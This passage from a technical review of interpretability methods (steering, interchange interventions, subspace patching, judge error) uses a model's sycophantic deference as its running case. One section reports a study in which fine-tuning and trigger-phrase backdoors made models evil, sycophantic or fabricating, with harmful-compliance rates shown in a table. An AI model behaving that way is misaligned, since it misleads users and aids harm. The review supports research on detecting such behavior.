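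The researchers also added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Its task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network, so they found no sign that the model had quickly converted the vector into a lasting state of its own. In another test, they swapped which of two labels stood for the correct answer. A vector that represented "give the correct answer" should then have favored the newly correct label. The unedited models mostly followed the new assignment, but the steering effect didn't reverse.

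The failure of the copied activation is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers made their edits at layers 7 and 8, but the heads that supplied the vectors appear to be in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. At the edited layers, the last token may not yet hold much information about the task, and later heads would still gather it from the shuffled examples. Repeating the copy at each later layer would show where the natural activation becomes enough. The reference edit can't show this, because it includes the last layer and so carries over the finished answer.

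Shih and colleagues recognize most of these limits. They tested one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama may not generalize. They edited only the last token, so a task state could still exist at other positions, be spread over several activations, or be built in later layers. They call the steering "unnatural" only in the sense that the push is much larger than the natural difference at the same site. Even so, the experiment shows that a vector can steer a model very effectively at a site where the model's own activation has almost no effect.

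### Why swaps can leave the natural range

Interchange interventions use values from real runs, but swapping only part of an activation can create a combination that the model never produces by itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a circle. Suppose a site has two coordinates, and the model's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc with center $c$ and radius $r$. Take a source activation at the disc's right edge and a base activation at its top edge:

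$$h(s) = c + (r, 0) \qquad h(b) = c + (0, r)$$

Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives $c + (r, r)$. Its distance from the center is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

so the edited activation lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with every convex shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In a box, each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are. In any other convex shape, some values never occur together, and enough swaps will eventually combine them.

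The researchers also measured how far edited activations were from natural ones in real models. They edited activations by adding a mean-difference vector, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces found by a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS). With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

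This doesn't invalidate the methods. An interchange test has to create new combinations, since otherwise it couldn't separate one variable from another. Grant and colleagues argue that a departure is harmless to a claim about a computation if it doesn't change the computation's result. For example, later layers might respond only to the sign of a "defer" switch. If the switch is usually at +2 on easy questions and +5 on hard ones, a swap can put +5 on an easy question for the first time, but the model will still treat it as "on".

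A departure is misleading when it activates part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small example with two classes, A and B. Each activation has four numbers, which feed three units, and the network answers A if any unit is active:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

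The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on $u_2$. The natural activations for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which turn on no units. Unit $u_3$ is never active on a natural input.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A, but only because $u_3$ becomes active. Adding the same vector to the other B activation also changes the answer to A, but through $u_1$, which the network uses for A. A researcher who looked only at the answers would see that the vector works every time, but not that it works by two routes, one of which the network never uses without intervention.

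Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, which the network normally chooses only when a separate context signal is at least 1. With $u_3$ active, the network chooses C once the signal passes 0.75, so the edit would look safe if it were tested only below that value.

One remedy is to move the edited activation back among the natural ones. In the example, moving it to the nearest point between the two A activations removes the effect. But that point is their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which also turns on no units, so averaging two natural activations can produce one the network doesn't recognize.

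Grant and colleagues prefer to train the alignment with a penalty for moving edited activations away from natural ones with the same high-level variable values. In a language model, a small penalty kept edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In artificial tasks, alignments whose edits stayed closer to natural activations also transferred better to classes they hadn't been trained on. The researchers caution that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden routes but don't eliminate it, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

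### The dispute over subspace patching

The sharpest disagreement about such routes concerns DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that swapping a subspace can create an "interpretability illusion". The swap makes the model behave as if a variable had changed by combining two directions, neither of which drives that behavior on ordinary inputs. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it stays almost constant on ordinary inputs.

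Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x) \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies but doesn't affect the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal to the output. Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. They can copy the third unit's value or swap the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction that combines the first two units equally.

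| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit copied from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, swapped along $v$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The swap along $v$ gives the right output even though it doesn't change the third unit. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the swap spreads this difference equally over the first two units, adding 2 to each. The second unit has a weight of 2 in the output, so the output rises by 4. The swap also gives the right output for any other pair of inputs, so no test of the output can distinguish the two patches.

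Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task described earlier. They used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode which name came first. An MLP is a likely place for the effect because its 3,072 internal activations pass through a matrix that outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later in the model.

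Swapping along the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, on new names and sentence templates. When the researchers dropped the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, the effect fell to 13.5%. Swapping the whole MLP activation increased the preference for the correct name by 8%. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

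By contrast, swapping along a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reversed the preference (a reduction of 140.7%). Most of the effect remained (127.5%) after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the most relevant later heads. The direction closely matched the one those heads respond to most. Makelov and colleagues concluded that DAS can find faithful directions, but that changing the output doesn't show that it has found one.

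"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" offers an explanation for why editing a fact works in layers where causal tracing doesn't find it, as Hase and colleagues had reported. It shows that ROME's weight edits are often roughly equivalent to editing an MLP's activations along one direction. When the part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores was removed, the edits almost completely stopped working. A fact edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in nearly any MLP, whether or not the fact was stored there.

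Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations occupy only a small part of activation space, and that the directions in which they vary need not line up with the directions that affect later layers. In the small network, for instance, all natural activations lie on the line $(x, 0, x)$, which has a component in directions that don't affect the output. On this view, the swap along $v$ reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

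Wu and colleagues also claim that the diagnostic test rejects the third unit, the one direction that everyone accepts. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change. But this happens because the vector is shorter than unit length. Rescaling it to unit length restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger.

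The rescaled test has the opposite fault, because it also accepts the suspect direction $v$. This network has one output, which depends on only one direction, so any patch along that direction changes the output completely. Without rescaling, $v$ keeps 40% of its effect and does better than the third unit. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the faulty direction in this network, though their calculation doesn't show why. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

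They also object to how the GPT-2 evidence was measured. The swap in the MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as DAS finding nothing. A percentage reduction in preference can also exaggerate a trivial change. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers this to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half, but the probability has barely changed. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three with this much influence would together change the answer.

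Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a related experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return one known answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024)*, the conference version of the original work, comes somewhat closer to this position. It attributes the illusion to naive uses of subspace patching and describes the effect as strongest when researchers overfit to a small dataset. Geiger, who had co-written Wu and colleagues' reply, is also an author of this version.

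The two sides largely agree on where GPT-2 holds the order of the names. Wu and colleagues also found it in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of about 70%, compared with 4% in the MLP. The attention output in that layer reached 48%, but no single head scored above 0%. The information therefore seems to be spread over several heads.

Researchers still dispute whether a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs counts as part of the model's computation. It shouldn't count for a localization claim, since a site that never varies on ordinary inputs can't explain differences between them. This argument is weaker in the small network, where Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the units are an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the hidden layer can make $v$ the faithful direction. The third unit then becomes the suspect combination of a direction that the output ignores and a dormant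 one. In GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are physically separate parts of the model.

### A test for behaviors

For a behavior such as deference, these results suggest using edits no larger than the differences that occur naturally at the site, and checking that their effect changes with the context as the causal model predicts. Researchers could find prompts with the same question and claim on which the model sometimes defers and sometimes doesn't, and measure how far apart the activations are. They could then report the edit's size as a multiple of that distance:

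$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\text{median}\,\lVert h_{\text{defer}} - h_{\text{firm}} \rVert}$$

By this measure, the steering vectors for Qwen and Llama had $\rho = 77$ and $\rho = 26$. A vector that needs a similar multiple to produce deference can control the model's behavior, but it is poor evidence that the model itself uses that site to control deference.

Researchers can vary the context by keeping the question fixed and changing what the user says, much as Shih and colleagues changed the next move. The table shows how three kinds of edit would affect a model that would otherwise answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

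| What the user says | Edit turns on deference | Edit suppresses the known answer | Edit supplies "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Sydney | Sydney | Some wrong answer, probably Sydney | Sydney |
| It is Melbourne | Melbourne | Some wrong answer, probably Melbourne | Sydney |
| It is Canberra | Canberra | Some wrong answer | Sydney |
| No opinion | Canberra | Some wrong answer | Sydney |

The prompts in the last two rows can reliably separate the first two kinds of edit, because a deference switch should make no difference there. Studies of deference usually use prompts with a wrong opinion, which can't reliably separate them. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) builds predictions of no effect into its method for finding subspaces. For each prompt, the researcher can state whether the variable matters, and if it doesn't, training rewards the edit for leaving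 the model's answer unchanged.

An edit can have a natural size and produce the right pattern of answers but still work through a dormant route. In the small copying network, the swap along $v$ has a length of 2.8, half the natural difference of 5.7 between the two runs, and it gives the right output for every pair of inputs. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the edit activates anything inside the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Swapping the whole activation at the site is a useful comparison. In GPT-2, the whole-MLP swap showed that the layer normally contributed nothing to the effect.

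If an edit fails at natural size, the model could still have a deference switch at another token, in a later layer or spread over several sites. Researchers would have to test those possibilities before ruling it out. A high success rate also doesn't show that the model itself uses the values an edit writes. Muratore and Mathis trained edits that produced a requested answer 94.8% of the time on new requests, more often than copying in a real activation at the same site did.

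## Whether a disposition is one variable

The tests for a "defer" switch assume that the switch exists. Researchers set $D$ according to what the model did, so $D$ can be 1 on two prompts even if different internal quantities were responsible. For two-digit addition, researchers can take a candidate variable, the carry, from arithmetic, but they have no comparable theory of the parts of deference, refusal or flattery.

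### One switch or several

One edit can easily change a behavior, which is some evidence that a single variable controls it. A vector averaged over hundreds of prompts can make a model more or less deferential on subjects those prompts don't cover, which would be surprising if each kind of deference had its own mechanism. But an average over several kinds of prompt contains part of each kind's direction, so adding it could affect several mechanisms at once.

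"Deference" may involve several mechanisms, because the term groups responses by how they look to an observer. A model could agree because it treats the user's claim as evidence, because it copies the answer it was given, or because a challenge suppresses its own answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues' results also suggest several mechanisms, since responses to stated opinions and to "Are you sure?" relied on partly different heads. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes distinct directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise, each of which researchers could steer without disrupting the others. The separation between the two kinds of agreement is stronger evidence, because most people would already count praise as a different behavior. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that different kinds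 of refusal have distinct directions, although steering along any of them has a similar effect on how often a model refuses.

Interchange interventions could help determine whether a disposition is one variable. Suppose researchers have found a site for $D$ using only prompts in which the user states an opinion. They take a source prompt in which the model abandoned its answer after "Are you sure?", and a base prompt in which the user stated an opinion and the model did not adopt it. If both kinds of pressure act through the same switch, copying the site's value from the source run into the base run should make the model adopt the base user's opinion. If the site holds a switch for stated opinions only, that switch is off in both prompts and the model's answer should not change.

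The result could also depend on depth. Let $D_1$ be a switch for stated opinions, $D_2$ a switch for challenges, and suppose that a later variable is on when either of them is:

$$D = \max(D_1, D_2)$$

The swap would then fail at the early site for $D_1$ and succeed at the later site for $D$. A researcher would report several mechanisms after studying early layers but only one after studying later layers.

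### Three modes of sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy into three modes: warm agreement to preserve harmony, flattery to win approval, and cautious agreement to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma 2 9B 948 invented situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading figures. A system prompt told the model to play a person with a personality matching one of the three modes or a neutral one. For each situation, they subtracted the activation under the neutral personality from the activation under each of the other three, which removed most of what the situation contributed.

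Probes identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onward. The activations might only have reflected which system prompt the model had received, so the researchers also wrote 80 scenarios without personality instructions, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. New probes distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 (58 of 60 scenarios) and 100% accuracy at layer 22.

The second experiment removed the system prompt, but each mode had its own kind of scenario: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or recognition, or a hostile person threatening retaliation, so a probe could succeed by recognizing hostility in the text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the situations. They also took probes trained with the personality prompts and tested them on the new scenarios. After they corrected for an overall shift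 between the two sets, accuracy was 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, where chance is 33.3%. That suggests some common content, but the personality prompts and the scenarios also shared themes such as conflict and social reward.

Different stages of processing appeared at different depths. The modes were furthest apart at layer 18. Ablating their directions had the largest effect at layer 22 for the harmony mode and layer 26 for the conflict-avoiding mode. Differences in the predicted next token began to grow around layer 23 and peaked around layers 32 and 33. A researcher who chose the layer with the clearest separation would therefore have found almost no effect from ablation.

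The causal part of this timeline rests on small effects. The researchers scored each ablation by how much it changed the next-token probabilities, on a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of setting the layer's output to zero. Ablating 32 directions scored 0.063 at most, up from 0.0008 at layer 18. This score isn't a probability of necessity (PN), because zeroing a layer damages grammar and everything else, so an edit could stop all flattery and still score low. The edits also changed only the last token, and later attention heads could retrieve the personality again from the prompt.

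Adding eight of a mode's directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the intended shift for flattery, 86% for harmony and 40% for conflict avoidance. The last two figures are unreliable, with standard deviations of about 230 percentage points across situations. The researchers didn't test whether an edit could turn one mode into another, which would be the most direct evidence that the modes are separate variables.

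Other results suggest that the modes are partly separate and partly shared. The strongest directions were nearly identical in all three and accounted for about 40% of the variation. Of 96 attention heads tested, 26 mattered more for the harmony mode than for the others, but none were specific to either of the other modes. The harmony and conflict-avoiding modes became more alike with depth, sharing 17 of 50 directions at layer 18 and 37 at layer 34. This is consistent with separate early variables feeding into a common later one, though shared directions alone don't show that the model uses them.

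### Character as a latent variable

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They argue for a more unified account, in which the training changes the model's character, a lasting disposition that affects responses across many tasks.

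They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers to questions from one of three fields: health, careers or car maintenance. The answers were written to sound evil, sycophantic or "hallucinating" (confidently making things up). The trained traits also appeared in the other fields. Training on incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores, but training on evil answers barely changed them, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the misbehavior.

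In a second intervention, they trained models on 500 examples with a trigger phrase and a bad answer, and 500 with no trigger and a good answer. The trigger increased the trained trait but not the other two. In a third, they framed 100 malicious instructions to suit the trained character. The table shows how often models responded with usable harmful instructions, and how often models trained with a trigger refused when it was absent.

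| Model and trait | Original model | After fine-tuning on the trait | Trigger-trained model, trigger present | Refusals without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 1% | 76% | 89% | 95% |
| Llama, sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 58% | 96% |
| Llama, hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| Qwen, evil | 0% | 81% | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen, sycophantic | 0% | 45% | 44% | 96% |
| Qwen, hallucinating | 0% | 81% | 88% | 96% |

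These large effects show that one kind of training can change behavior in many settings, but not that the change passes through one variable. Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a network, so the same examples could change several mechanisms together. A trigger phrase is a single cause in the prompt, but it too could activate several mechanisms.

The internal evidence is weaker than the behavioral evidence. Su and colleagues built a vector for the evil trait and found that activations extended further along it when responses were more evil, including in successful attacks, but they describe this evidence as correlational. To test for a single variable, they could copy the relevant part of an activation from a health conversation into one about car repair and check whether the trait transfers. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) describes a related design that derives a trait's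 representation by comparing high- and low-trait responses to the same situations, then steers with it in both directions in a separate set of situations and in broader social tasks. Success would be good evidence that the representation gives general control over the trait, but not evidence of the mechanism behind it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each study partly recovered the division that its researchers had built into the data. Su and colleagues generated all their sycophantic examples with one instruction that asked for both flattery and servile agreement, so their experiment was unlikely to separate the two. Jain and colleagues began with three personality descriptions and found three groups of activations.

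### Predicting a long response

Even with the right variables, researchers need a prediction they can check against the network's output. For a question about a capital city, the prediction can be a single word, such as "Sydney." But if someone asks for comments on a business plan, turning on deference could produce thousands of different replies.

One solution is to ask for a short answer. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reduces a model's opinion of a statement to a digit $d$ from 1 to 7 and rescales it to a score between −1 and 1 with $s = (d-4)/3$. The researchers sampled 30 answers per prompt and calculated confidence intervals before activation patching. Repeated sampling matters because a model may defer on one attempt but not the next. Even with 30 samples, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so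 many apparent changes on a single prompt could be chance.

Another solution is to predict a property of the whole response. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) defines an outcome as a set of texts, such as all texts about politics, and examines how the prompt changes the probability of that set. For deference, the set could contain every reply that endorses the user's claim in the base prompt. A set of all deferential replies would be too broad, because it would also include replies that endorse the user's claim in the source prompt. The test could not then distinguish a switch from a copied answer.

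Muratore and Mathis note that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) uses only the output that the high-level causal model predicts. Researchers can therefore list the possible answers and state how a swap should change them, without writing a full algorithm. The method takes its targets from the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't require a correct answer. This is useful for dispositions, which often have none. On science questions where the source run had given a wrong answer, swapping a subspace trained on these targets transferred that answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on correct answers. But Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that it may be hard to list suitable answers for an abstract variable, and a list alone doesn't explain how deference arises.

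### The error a judge adds

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues note in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* that having people or other models judge free-form text is costly and gives only coarse feedback on an edit. In a later version, *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026), they choose components by measuring how much each one contributes to the contrast between paired long responses, which gives the search a more specific target than a judge's overall verdict. Sycophancy is one of their three tasks.

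A judge's mistakes also distort the results. Let $q_1$ be the share of deferential replies that the judge correctly identifies, $q_0$ the share of other replies that it correctly clears, and $\hat{p}$ the share it labels deferential. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.8, and an ablation lowers the true rate of deference from 50% to 10%. The rate measured by the judge will fall from 55% to 27%, a drop of 28 percentage points instead of 40. The range of IIA shrinks in the same way. If half the swaps should turn deference on and the other half should turn it off, a perfect site will score 85% instead of 100%, and a site with no effect will score 15% instead of 0%.

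The formula corrects this only if the judge's error rates are known and stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction can fail when a judge's errors differ between models, or when the responses used to measure those errors are too few or unlike the ones being tested. Editing a model can cause the same problem. Suppose an edit makes agreement less effusive but leaves the true rate of deference at 50%, and the judge now detects only 60% of deferential replies. The judged rate will fall from 55% to 40%, and the edit will seem to have reduced deference. Researchers therefore need to check the judge against human labels on edited responses as well as ordinary ones.

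In the study of sycophancy modes, two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed closely on how sycophantic replies were (their scores had a correlation of 0.95). But they correctly identified which of five personalities had produced a reply only 57.8% and 57.5% of the time. For the conflict-avoiding personality, the figures were 18.7% and 39.3%, where chance is 20%. Even a perfect edit from one mode to another could therefore look like a failure. The replies may be hard to tell apart, in which case a better judge wouldn't help much.

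### Finding the inputs on which a causal model holds

If a disposition has several mechanisms, a causal model with one variable may work for some prompts and fail for others. An average IIA hides this pattern. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for it in the results of individual swaps. Their work extends the 2021 search for subsets on which an abstraction holds exactly.

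Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose a site for each high-level variable, using distributed alignment search (DAS) or another method.
3. Draw a graph with one point for each input, and join two points if swaps in both directions match the causal model for every variable. Then look for a large group in which nearly all the points are joined.
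4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to that group.

Finding the largest such group is impractical in a big graph, so the researchers start separately from each of the ten inputs with the most connections. They keep adding inputs as long as at least 98% of the pairs remain joined, then take the largest group.

One test used prompts that list ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement. In Gemma 2 2B, only 24% of pairs were joined. The group that fit the causal model consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and questions about the middle six mostly fell outside it. Because this group was chosen for its high score, the result needed testing on new inputs. There, selecting by position gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting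 with a classifier that used the model's internal features gave 98%.

The results for factual recall are less informative. Li and colleagues tested a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that was supposed to hold the language of a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% within groups made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. The researchers conclude that the subspace separates a few languages instead of representing language in general. The groups help explain the low overall score, but the high score within them isn't evidence that the causal model is right there. Swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the answer, so a subspace with no effect would also score well.

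Failures can also suggest a better causal model. In a logic task, a small network had to answer "true" if two conditions both held or if a third condition held. A site proposed for the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. The inputs that fit the causal model were mainly those on which the first two conditions didn't both hold, so the answer depended only on the third. This suggested that the site encoded the third condition, and that the causal model needed a separate variable for the first two.

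For deference, researchers could build such a graph from prompts that apply several kinds of pressure. If prompts with stated opinions formed one group and challenges such as "Are you sure?" formed another, that would be evidence for separate variables. Each group would need some prompts on which the model deferred and some on which it did not, because otherwise the causal model would predict no change from swaps within the group. The evidence so far comes mostly from causal models with one variable and from short answers. Li and colleagues expect large consistent groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

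### Predicting behavior on new kinds of input

A variable that accounts for a disposition should also help predict what a model will do in unfamiliar settings. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea about answer correctness in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They located causal variables in Llama 3 8B on ordinary inputs, then used them to try to predict whether its answers would be right after changes such as a new language, spelling errors or a different prompt format.

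Their main method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from a new prompt and inserts it into runs on several older prompts that the network answered correctly. If the outputs match the causal model's predictions, the method predicts that the network's answer to the new prompt is also correct. The table compares this method with the network's confidence and with probes trained to recognize correct answers. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. One task asks whether an item's price falls within a range, and the other is the name-completion task described earlier.

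| Method | Prices, usual currency | Prices, new currency | Names, usual | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe at the last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe at the causal variable | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both probes did better than counterfactual simulation on the usual prices, but became much less accurate when the currency changed. Across five tasks with two changes each, counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of 10 cases and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. This is good evidence that we can learn things about new inputs from causal variables that we often can't learn from readable information.

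Dispositions will probably be harder to predict than answers to these tasks. Causal methods did no better than confidence on the ordinary MMLU questions, perhaps because the questions share little except their multiple-choice format, which left the causal model very incomplete. Open-ended responses were easier to handle when the researchers had rules for extracting the relevant content. On an instruction-following task, using such rules instead of the first few tokens raised the counterfactual simulation score from 0.727 to 0.919. The researchers note that these rules usually require prior knowledge of the task.

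Sites with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some early sites had a high IIA and still predicted poorly on new kinds of input. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. They propose choosing between sites with similar IIA by how well they predict correctness. For deference, this could mean finding a site that controls deference on geography questions and testing whether it predicts deference in medical conversations. The method may favor later sites, though, because more of the possible errors have already occurred by then. A late site could therefore predict deference better than the earlier site where the pressure first takes effect.
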